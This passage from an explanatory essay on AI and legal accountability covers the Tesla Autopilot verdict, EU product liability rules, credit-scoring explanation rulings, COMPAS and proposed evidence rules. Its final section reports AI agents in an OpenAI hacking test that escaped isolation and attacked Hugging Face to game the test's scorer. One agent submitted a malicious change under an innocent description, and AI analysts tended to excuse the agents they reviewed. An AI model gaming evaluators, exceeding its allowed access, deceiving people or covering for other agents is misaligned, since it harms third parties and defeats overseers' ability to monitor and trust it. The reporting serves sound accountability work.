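- *What happened that night.* The snapshot and other records showed what the car had detected, what McGee was doing with the pedals and which alerts he got.

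These match three of the five kinds of understanding described earlier: purpose and limits, measured behaviour, and the record of an event. The jurors also needed to know, at least roughly, why the car did not brake. Tesla said the car had detected the Tahoe in "shadow mode", in which software gathers data for future features but cannot brake or steer. The emergency braking that was active responded only to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane.

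The jurors had to judge Tesla's decision about how the car should respond, which the company's engineers could explain in ordinary language. They did not have to understand how a neural network recognises a pedestrian, because the recognition had worked. If the network had missed the Tahoe, the victims' side would have had much more trouble showing what was wrong with the car.

### How Tesla's share came to $243 million

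The jury held Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and McGee 67%. It awarded compensation for what Angulo and Benavides's family had suffered, and *punitive damages*, which are meant to punish the defendant. Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* gives the whole verdict as $329 million. Subtracting the $200 million in punitive damages leaves $129 million in compensation, of which Tesla owes a third:

| Part of the verdict | Jury's total | Tesla's part |
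|---|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides's estate | About $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $242.6 million |

The jury could award compensation by finding only that the product was defective, but Florida law allows punitive damages only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, compares this to the standard for manslaughter. More than four fifths of the $243 million therefore depends on how seriously Tesla's people were at fault, which depends on what they knew and did. Blame and compensation are separate questions, but the same jury decided both after hearing the same witnesses.

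In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict and said the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, where the case, No. 26-10858, is pending.

Even if Tesla loses on everything else, it may pay less. It argues that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation it owes, which would cut them to about $128 million and its total bill to about $170 million. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that the company also relies on an agreement the two sides made before the trial. If the cap were based on the full $129 million in compensation instead, it would be $387 million, and the $200 million in punitive damages would stand. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits punitive damages to the amount of its share of the compensation, which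 would make the total about $85 million.

### Objections to the verdict

Tesla says that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". It had usually succeeded in blaming the driver before. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the driver in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash had been drinking, and the jury cleared the company. This time the victims were bystanders, who had not chosen to rely on Autopilot. McGee was more than a moral crumple zone, since he could easily have prevented the crash, but a jury can still find that a defect in the car also caused the death.

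Tesla has a better argument about causation. The victims' experts conceded that McGee might have looked down for his phone in a car without Autopilot, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without it. One of them, the engineer Mary Cummings, thought McGee had come to rely on the car to make up for his lapses, but she had no study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused drivers. But research on complacency makes her account believable, and McGee's 23 strikeouts suggest a habit. Cummings also thought that changes Tesla made in a later recall would probably have suspended him from Autopilot that day.

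The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the Chamber and three other business groups filed, objects that ordinary buyers could not have expected the missing features because they were not standard in 2019. This is convincing for braking, since the victims' side never identified a car that would have stopped and Tesla's fear of false alarms was reasonable. It is less convincing for the geofence, because Cadillac had shown that one was feasible and Tesla had told drivers where they should not use automatic steering. Tesla replies that its system followed lane markings and was not built around maps. But the car already limited Autopilot to 45 mph when it was not on a highway, so it must have had some way of telling roads apart.

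The business groups also warn that if adding one safety feature exposes a company to lawsuits for leaving out others, companies will add fewer. Some might, but others could restrict a feature to the roads it was designed for, which would be an improvement. Finding out which response is more common requires evidence, and the groups' brief relies mainly on argument.

The strongest objections concern the $200 million in punitive damages. The Washington Legal Foundation argues that Florida courts almost never allow such damages over car defects, especially when the manufacturer met industry standards, worked to reduce the risks and was not the main cause of the harm. In 2025, a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in *Tesla v. Banner*, another Autopilot case, and Tesla considers the evidence in the two cases practically identical.

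Tesla also thinks the argument over the snapshot turned the jury against it. Judge Bloom ruled that the missing data was irrelevant to punitive damages, but she let the victims' lawyers argue that it showed Tesla knew its product was defective. Cummings later told journalists she thought the jury had awarded the punitive damages because of a cover-up. She was not a juror and may be wrong, but if she is right, the jury punished Tesla for something the judge had not found it had done.

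Elon Musk's statements raise a similar problem. McGee said they had not influenced his decision to buy the car. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) also reports that the court criticised the victims' lawyers for taking some of the statements out of context.

In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia backed Tesla, asking the appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least apply the cap of three times the compensation, according to the Chinese technology site Kuai Keji (快科技, 2026).

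### Europe's new rule

The European Union has rewritten its law on defective products, partly with AI in mind. The 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Like the 1985 directive it replaces, it imposes strict liability. It also makes clear that software, including an AI system, is a product, whether sold separately or inside a car. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business.

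Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This is close to Florida's consumer-expectations test, but the phrase "entitled to expect" lets a court require more safety than buyers have come to expect. Courts must consider foreseeable use, which can include lapses of concentration, and whether the product can keep learning after its sale. The manufacturer of Matthias's lifts could not escape liability by arguing that the lifts had changed their own settings, because it had designed them to do so.

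Injured people still have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered harm and that the defect caused it. That can be very difficult when the evidence is on the company's servers and the product contains a neural network. The directive helps in two ways.

One is disclosure. Once the injured person has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to hand over the relevant evidence it has. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, so a company should not be able to comply by delivering terabytes of unlabelled sensor data.

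The other is a set of *presumptions*, which are conclusions that a court must accept unless the company disproves them. A court must presume that the product was defective if any of these is true:

- The company failed to disclose relevant evidence when the court required it.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule that was meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use.

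Florida, like Europe, has a presumption of product defect. *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, 2026) discusses it in connection with a $103 million award against Ford over a modified Mustang that exploded. The state's appeals court upheld the award in 2026.

If a European court accepts that a product was defective and the harm is of a kind that the defect typically causes, the court must presume that the defect caused the harm.

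Another presumption applies if, even after disclosure, the injured person faces excessive difficulties in proving the defect, the causal link or both, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. The person then only has to show that the defect or the link is likely. The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and says that people do not have to explain an AI system's characteristics to show that their difficulties are excessive.

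The company can rebut any of these presumptions and dispute that the difficulties are excessive. It can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available rather than common industry practice, which narrows the defence.

Each EU country has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026, and some details will differ. For example, countries may restrict the defence that a defect was undiscoverable, and their courts will have to decide what probability counts as "likely". If a country misses the deadline, its residents will be in a weaker position, because people generally cannot sue a private company under a directive itself. The country's courts would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as the wording of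 that law allowed.

### The AI liability proposal that the EU dropped

The directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. The job applicant who lost an interview because she had cared for her father could not use it, since she suffered none of these harms. The family of the man with sepsis could use it against the company that sold the triage model but not against the hospital, which did not make the model.

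In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help with claims like these. Claimants would still have had to show someone's fault, such as a breach of a rule on human oversight. But courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the fault had led to the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against a hospital or an employer therefore still depend mainly on national law, which differs between countries.

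### The same crash under the directive

Suppose that in Spain in 2027, a company sells a car much like McGee's. A driver reaches for his phone on a country road, and the car kills a woman and injures a man. The injured man and the woman's family sue the manufacturer.

They begin with what outsiders can find out: the police report, the manual's warning about unsuitable roads, and witnesses who say the car did not slow down. This evidence would probably make the claim plausible enough for the court to order the company to disclose its crash data, the driver's record of strikeouts, and its own tests of other designs.

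If the company replied that it did not have the crash data, the family would only need to show that the company had the data at its disposal and failed to hand it over. The court would then presume that the car was defective, even without proof of a cover-up. In Florida, the victims' side recovered its costs and could tell the jury about the episode, but still had to prove the defect. The Spanish family might have trouble showing that the data existed, though. In Florida, that took a hacker, who told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened its controls so much that he could not do it again.

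If the company did hand over the data, the family might not need a presumption. They would know that the car had detected the parked vehicle and not braked, and could argue about geofences and cameras as the lawyers in Miami did. The court might well decide that their difficulties were not excessive. EU law also requires new cars to warn drivers who look away from the road for too long. If this car had not done so, the family could try to show that it failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement.

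Suppose instead that the data shows the car detecting nothing, because its neural network failed to recognise a vehicle parked side-on in the dark, and nobody can explain the failure. The presumption about excessive difficulty was written for this situation. The family's expert drives the same model of car towards a parked vehicle 200 times at night. It fails to detect the vehicle 30 times, while a competitor's car fails four times. On this evidence, a court could find that a defect was likely and presume that there was one.

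The company could rebut the presumption with its own evidence. It might replay the sensor data from that night and show that mud had blocked the camera, or that the driver's foot on the accelerator would have overridden the brakes anyway. Saying that nobody can explain the network would not help. If the evidence remained inconclusive, the family would win only because of the presumption. The directive thus places the burden of opacity on the party that chose to sell an opaque product and can test it most easily.

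The directive would also change how much the manufacturer owes, because a third party's carelessness does not reduce its liability to the victims. On the Miami jury's figures, the company would owe the whole $129 million, less anything the driver had already paid, rather than a third of it. It could then try to recover a share from the driver, but few drivers could pay $86 million. The Spanish victims would probably still receive much less than the Miami jury awarded, because European courts usually award far less for pain and suffering and the directive does not provide for punitive damages. They could, however, collect the full amount from the manufacturer.

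### Paying without learning the cause

In the version where the network missed the parked vehicle, the company could pay the family without anyone finding out what had gone wrong, and other owners would go on driving with the same software. Paying may still be better than leaving the family with nothing while researchers spend years trying to explain the network. Having to keep paying also gives the company a reason to look for the cause itself, but the strength of that reason depends on the amounts. If a fault kills one person every two years and each death costs the company $3 million, the company would need more than 25 years to recover the cost of a $40 million repair.

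Settlements can keep the cause of a crash secret even when the parties know it. By the time of the Miami verdict, Tesla had settled at least four similar cases before trial. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, Angulo and Benavides's sister Neima turned down "a lot of money" in a confidential settlement because they wanted the public to know what had happened. "We have this relief that the world knows," she said. The EU's directive requires member states to publish final judgments from their appeal courts, but it does not require companies to publish settlements.

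A verdict may not show what caused the crash either. The Miami jury considered allegations of three design defects and a lack of warnings, and Tesla complains that nobody can tell which of them the jury accepted. An engineer trying to prevent the next crash would not know from the verdict whether to add a geofence, a camera or a clearer warning.

Safety investigators are better placed to find out, because they do not have to decide who pays. The NTSB, which investigated the Tempe crash, had also investigated an earlier fatal crash involving Autopilot. In 2017, more than a year before McGee's crash, it recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to check that drivers are paying attention. These recommendations covered two of the three alleged defects, but the NTSB could not require Tesla to fix them. Tesla, one of six manufacturers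 that were sent the recommendations, did not respond. It says that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the regulator that can order recalls, later rejected them. The regulator nevertheless came to criticise how Tesla monitored its drivers, and Tesla recalled its cars in 2023, though it still did not add a geofence.

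## A credit refusal, a prison sentence and the explanation a court can demand

Some people who challenge an automated decision want reasons more than money. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check had rated her a poor credit risk. She tried to find out why, and her case reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which ruled in February 2025 on what explanation she could demand.

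### A refused phone contract

The CJEU's judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), refers to the woman as CK. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, had assessed her for the phone company. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK this information. The credit agency replied that its method was a trade secret, and lost in court in 2019.

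CK still learned very little. Dun & Bradstreet had told her that it gave certain data about her "equal weighting" and had sent her a score that suggested very good credit, but it had not explained why the phone company had received the opposite assessment. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the 2019 ruling, decided that Dun & Bradstreet had already said enough, although the firm had added nothing since the ruling.

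CK took the city to court, and the court appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose to her. The expert's list included the data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. It also included scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. The Vienna court then asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required.

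### Why a formula is not enough

The CJEU held that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard, because they are not concise and intelligible enough. The company cannot excuse itself by saying that its calculations are complicated. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

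The words "actually applied" mean that Dun & Bradstreet has to explain the method behind the phone company's score, even if it used a different one for the score it showed CK. A lender should also fail this requirement if it asks a language model to assess an applicant and just passes on the model's stated reasons, which may be no more accurate than Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it adds numbers.

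As the expert in Vienna had seen, CK could understand a plain explanation, but without the formula she could not tell whether it was true. The CJEU's ruling on trade secrets partly addresses this. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. An official or a judge may therefore see the formula even if CK never does. The CJEU also ruled that the GDPR does not allow a law like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

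### How authorities and courts have applied the ruling

The CJEU interprets EU law, and the national court decides the dispute. The CJEU's interpretation also binds other national courts that face a similar question (CJEU press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the finance industry's trade body within two weeks. It said that a general description of credit scoring would probably not be enough, that explanations must address the individual's own case, and that it could fine companies that did not comply. In September, the privacy campaign group noyb (2025) reported that the authority had found a fully automated credit rating by the agency KSV1870 unlawful. The rating had prevented a customer from getting an energy contract, and the authority told both the agency and the energy company to explain their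 decisions.

A German court reached a similar result that November, ruling that the credit agency SCHUFA had to explain the factors and weighting behind one consumer's score of 85.96%, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. A lender had rejected the consumer's loan application after receiving the score.

Many disputes depend first on whether a computer made the decision at all. Credit agencies argue that they only supply a score and that the bank or phone company decides. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, the CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score draws strongly on it. An applicant may therefore have to show how heavily a bank relied on her score, which she has little way of knowing.

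Courts have disagreed about when a credit score counts as an automated decision. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes how a court in Bamberg, Bavaria, inferred heavy reliance on the score from its commercial use and from letters that banks had sent. Other Bavarian courts have dismissed claims because they saw no automated decision. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that a court rejected one agency's claim that it made no such decisions. But Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has since set aside a November 2025 ruling on credit scoring after a company appealed.

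### What would have changed the result

The CJEU's suggestion about different data resembles a method that Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in 2017, partly with the GDPR in mind. A *counterfactual explanation* describes a small change to a person's data that would have led to a different decision. To find one, a program alters the data, runs the model again and keeps searching for the altered version that makes this sum as small as possible:

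λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real data, x′ is the altered data, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered data, and y′ is the score she needed. The first part is large if f(x′) is still far from y′, and the second, d, measures how much the program has changed the data. The number λ sets how strongly the search favours reaching the required score over keeping the changes small. The method doesn't require anyone to understand the model's internal mechanism, so it also works on a neural network.

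Suppose, with invented numbers, that a phone company requires a score of 520. Everyone starts with 500 points. The agency adds 2 points for each month at the current address and 4 for each €100 of monthly income. It deducts 40 for each late payment in the past two years and 30 for living in a postcode where many people fail to pay. An applicant has lived at her address for 8 months, earns €2,000 a month, has two late payments on file and lives in one of those postcodes. Her score is 500 + 16 + 80 − 80 − 30 = 486, so the company refuses her.

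| Change to her data | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| One late payment instead of two | 526 | Accept |
| 25 months at her address instead of 8 | 520 | Accept |
| Income of €2,850 instead of €2,000 | 520 | Accept |
| A postcode with no deduction | 516 | Refuse |

The first line gives her something to contest. If one of the late payments belongs to someone with the same name, she can prove it and ask for a new decision. She might never have checked her payment record if the company had told her only that her score was too low.

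But she may not get the first line. The program has to compare months with euros and late payments, so Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that item typically varies between people. If the typical variation is 34 months, €500 and one late payment, the three successful changes have sizes of 0.5, 1.7 and 1. The program would choose the smallest and report that she would have got the contract after 25 months at her address. This is true but gives her nothing to dispute. A company that wanted to avoid complaints could also choose the least awkward of several true explanations.

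The postcode might not appear. It lowered her score by 30 points, nearly as much as a late payment, but she would have been refused even without that deduction, so changing one detail at a time misses it. With a different postcode and two more months at her address, she would have scored exactly 520. She would find this out only if the agency tried changing two details at once.

A counterfactual can also be bad advice. If she moved to a better postcode, she would gain 30 points but lose the 16 she had earned at her old address, which would leave her with 500. The table also doesn't show whether people with two late payments are worse customers, or whether it is fair to count her neighbours' debts against her. To argue about the postcode, she needs to know the main factors and roughly how much each counted, as well as the nearest change that would have helped.

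### Which decisions need an explanation

The law does not demand reasons for everything. A jury normally gives none for its verdict, and a manufacturer can owe compensation for a defective product whatever its reasons for the design. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez, Mason Kortz and colleagues looked at when society asks people to explain their decisions, and found three conditions that usually have to hold:

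- The decision affects someone other than the person who made it.
- Knowing about a mistake would be of some use, for example because someone could reverse the decision or pay compensation.
- There is some reason to think that a mistake has occurred or will occur.

"Accountability of AI Under the Law: The Role of Explanation" recommends that the law, for now, hold AI systems to about the same standard of explanation as people. An explanation here gives the main factors in a decision, whether changing one of them would have changed the outcome, or why two similar cases ended differently. It does not have to follow every step of the computation. The paper also warns that engineers have to do extra work to design systems that provide explanations, and that statistical evidence may sometimes be enough instead.

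CK's case meets all three conditions. It meets the last because the score she saw contradicted the one that led to her being refused the contract. Most people refused credit have no such clue. If they had to show a likely mistake before getting an explanation, those with the least information would be the least able to ask for more. The GDPR avoids this problem because applicants can ask for an explanation without suspecting a mistake.

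### Eric Loomis's risk score

The three conditions apply even more clearly when a judge sends someone to prison. In 2013, prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a program sold by Northpointe that estimates how likely people are to reoffend. It rated Loomis a high risk on all three scales. The judge cited the risk assessment among his reasons for ruling out probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

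Northpointe treated the weight of each factor as a trade secret, so neither the judge nor Loomis could see how the program calculated the scores. Loomis argued that he had a constitutional right to a sentence based on accurate information, and that he could not check the accuracy of a secret calculation. He also objected that the scores described groups of people rather than him, and that they took his sex into account.

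In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis had seen the scores and could check the information behind them, which came from public records and his own answers to questions. It accepted COMPAS's use of sex as a factor because this made the predictions more accurate, and it found no proof that the judge had relied on sex in sentencing. The judge had also given other reasons for the sentence, and said later that he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS.

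The court did set limits. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report that includes COMPAS scores must also warn the judge that:

- the company has refused, on grounds of trade secrecy, to disclose how it weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the scores rely on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual;
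- some studies have raised the question of whether the program disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- the program compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet checked it on Wisconsin's population;
- the program's original purpose was to help corrections officials after sentencing, not to help judges choose a sentence.

The court's reasoning is weak mainly because correct inputs do not guarantee a correct score. Loomis could confirm the number of his past arrests, but not whether the program gave them too much weight. Under the CJEU's ruling, CK has a right to check her data and a separate right to learn how the company used it, while Loomis could only check his data.

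The warnings do not solve this problem. An unsigned 2017 note in the *Harvard Law Review* pointed out that they tell judges to be sceptical without telling them how sceptical to be. A judge who reads that a score may be too high for a Black defendant does not know whether to lower it slightly or ignore it. The limits are also hard to apply. The court let judges use the scores when considering whether an offender could safely stay in the community, which is very close to deciding whether to send him to prison.

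The Wisconsin Supreme Court did not understand COMPAS well either. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that this lack of understanding was a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how the program worked and received few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief, but the majority had turned it down.

In 2016, journalists at ProPublica tested COMPAS without the formula by comparing its scores in a Florida county with what the defendants did over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, the program had labelled 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher-risk. Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims can be true when one group has a higher overall rate of rearrest, so a court would have to decide which kind of fairness matters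 more, which is not a question about how the program works.

COMPAS was opaque mainly because of secrecy. Northpointe's guide describes the COMPAS violence score as a weighted sum of items such as age and history of violence. An expert could have examined it quickly if a court had ordered the company to disclose the weights in confidence. In 2018, the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that a simple formula using only age and number of previous convictions predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, so a state that needed a risk score could have used one that everyone in the courtroom could understand.

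### When a person makes the final decision

Loomis might not have fared much better under the GDPR's right to an explanation, because a judge made the final decision. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers more such decisions. It applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. If that person considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand that the organisation explain the AI system's role in it and its main elements. The systems include tools for assessing creditworthiness, choosing job applicants and helping judges apply the law.

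The job applicant who scored 57 when she needed 60 could use this right even if a manager had signed her rejection. The employer would have to tell her that the tool had scored her CV and that the manager had relied on the score. It might also have to mention the deduction for gaps in employment, depending on what counts as a "main element", which the Act does not define. If courts follow the CJEU's reasoning in CK's case, giving her only the score should not be enough.

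Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation, so it fills gaps left by the GDPR. People probably cannot rely on it until the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply in December 2027.

### A proposed American rule on AI evidence

Either side in a court case can also offer AI output as evidence. In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert witnesses to use reliable methods and apply them reliably. This covers an expert who uses an AI tool, but it does not clearly cover someone who has no idea how a face recognition program works and merely "pressed the button" (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*).

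The committee that Judge Jesse Furman chairs proposed a new Rule 707 to close this gap. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* mentions the committee's example of an AI report concluding that a doctor had missed a diagnosis. Suppose that the family of the man with sepsis sues in a federal court and offers a report like this, with no expert to support it. Under the draft that the committee revised in May 2026, the family would have to show that the report:

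1. will help the judge or jury;
2. rests on sufficient facts or data;
3. comes from reliable principles and methods;
4. applies them reliably to the facts of the case.

The family would normally need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the report. In exceptional circumstances, the court could accept other proof, such as convincing tests and studies showing a low error rate. The family would also have to give the hospital reasonable notice, so it had a fair chance to respond.

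Under a note attached to the draft, a court should in most cases find that a party offering AI that nobody can explain has not shown that the AI's method is reliable. The party could overcome this problem by having an expert describe how engineers trained the system and by showing, for instance through validation studies, that it rarely makes mistakes. The drafters therefore give tests much the same role as do philosophers who think reliability can replace explanation.

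The note tells judges to ask whether the system's training data represents the relevant population and whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances. These questions would matter a great deal for a man on beta-blockers, since a low overall error rate could hide a much higher one for patients like him. The note also asks whether the system's output can be reproduced and whether independent evaluators and the other side have access to it.

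The rule may never take effect. Some commentators told the committee that there was no problem yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most thought the original phrase "machine-generated" was too broad, and the revised draft refers to artificial intelligence instead. In May, the committee decided not to publish the new draft for comment until it had consulted technical experts. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled a symposium for October on whether the rule was needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that by then or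 soon after, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) presents an article by Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School that offers a rival proposal. Bellin worries that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. He would extend the rule against *hearsay* to AI statements. That rule generally prevents witnesses from repeating what someone else told them, and courts could use its existing exceptions to decide which AI statements to admit. Furman's committee thought hearsay law a poor fit because its usual remedy is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Judges already know the hearsay rules, which is an advantage of Bellin's approach, but they would still need a way to find out whether a particular system was reliable.

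Neither proposal would have helped Loomis much. His case was in state court, and the federal rules of evidence generally do not apply at sentencing anyway. The rules could therefore keep an unreliable AI report from a jury during a trial, but the judge could still read a similar report when choosing the sentence.

### What an expert can understand for a judge

Judges regularly decide cases about drugs, bridges and DNA without being chemists, engineers or biologists. They can also rely on an expert for much of what they need to know about an AI system, as long as the expert has access to it. In the invented credit case, a court could let an expert study the agency's formula in confidence. The expert could report that the postcode had lowered the applicant's score by 30 points, even though the agency's explanation mentioned only her time at her address.

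The judge would have to understand what the finding meant and how the expert had tested it, but would not have to follow the calculation. If the agency disagreed, its own expert could run the same case with a different postcode, and the judge could compare the two results. With a neural network, the expert might have no readable formula, but could still change the inputs and measure how often the model was wrong about similar people.

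Even the best expert leaves some questions to the judge. An expert can find out that a lender uses postcodes, but the judge has to decide whether the law allows it. With access to the risk-scoring program and past cases, an expert could have told Loomis's judge how often people with similar scores had reoffended, and how much less reliable the score was for some groups. The judge would still have had to decide whether that risk justified keeping Loomis in prison, and to give him reasons he could challenge on appeal.

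## The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face and who could investigate it

An expert can explain a system to a judge only if someone has given the expert access to it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers. Three outside researchers were able to study the agents' records because OpenAI invited them. California's attorney general later accused OpenAI of thwarting his inquiry.

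The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. They seem to have attacked it mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The attack lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

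### What the two companies could see

Hugging Face could see what the intruder did on the company's servers. Its analysts counted roughly 17,600 automated actions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The company suspected an AI agent acting on its own, but NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* indicates that it did not learn whose agent it was until the following week. Until then, Hugging Face was in much the same position as the software maintainer whom an OpenClaw agent had attacked.

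OpenAI had far better records, including a written trace of almost everything the agents did and thought, but it was slower to notice. According to The Decoder, OpenAI took at least a week after the first signs of trouble to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. A written trace can help prevent harm only if a person or a program reads it in time.

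The public knew little at first. In late July, neither company had disclosed the exact date of the attack, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that the company was still trying to understand what had happened (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI promised a technical report and published one on 26 August. The newsletter Platformer points out that nothing required the company to publish this much detail.

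### Three researchers and 1,300 transcripts

On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which describes what they found at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety group. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

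The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They started with about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had chosen these by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they helped the researchers follow the attack but couldn't reliably show how many agents stayed out of it. In their drafts, the researchers noted the gaps in the evidence, and OpenAI invited them back. On the third visit, in mid-August, it gave them 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board that week. Together with the earlier set, that made about 1,300.

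They also checked for missing transcripts, using more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on the board. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the transcript of the agent that had sent each one, and estimated that the agents in their collection had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages. An auditor whose evidence comes from the company under investigation should probably always try a similar check. It still relies on the company's records, but the company would have to falsify two sets of them consistently to hide an agent.

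The transcripts corrected Hugging Face's early belief that the intruder was after the answers to a test. According to Wijk and colleagues, most of the agents focused more on the scorer. Many had a task that was impossible to complete in the way the instructions demanded, which the test's creators estimate is true of 30–40% of the programs the agents had to attack. These agents already had a way to produce a correct answer, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI had not set up any such check. The correction matters for prevention because a developer who believed the first account might concentrate on hiding the answers better.

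Young's experiments with hints showed that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached a decision. The agents' reasoning is better evidence than usual here, because hundreds of them gave similar reasons and acted on them for days. Of 533 agents active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in, although agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unrelated to their assigned tasks.

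The researchers could not confirm these reasons by experiment. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI calls HPIM ("highly-persistent internal model"). After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted HPIM and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just hacked another company, but it also made the best evidence unavailable. The company that sold the hiring tool could delete one instruction and see how the applicant's score changed, but nobody could run a similar test on HPIM, such as giving it a task it was able to complete and seeing whether it still joined the attack.

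### Evidence that only an AI can read

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read one, and three people working full-time would need more than 20 years to read all 1,300. The researchers had six days, so they used AI agents to read the transcripts and chose a small number of passages to check themselves.

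The AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the researchers did not catch for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to side with the agents they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to Hugging Face's private code and gave it an innocent description. The AI analyst did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers asked a second AI analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh.

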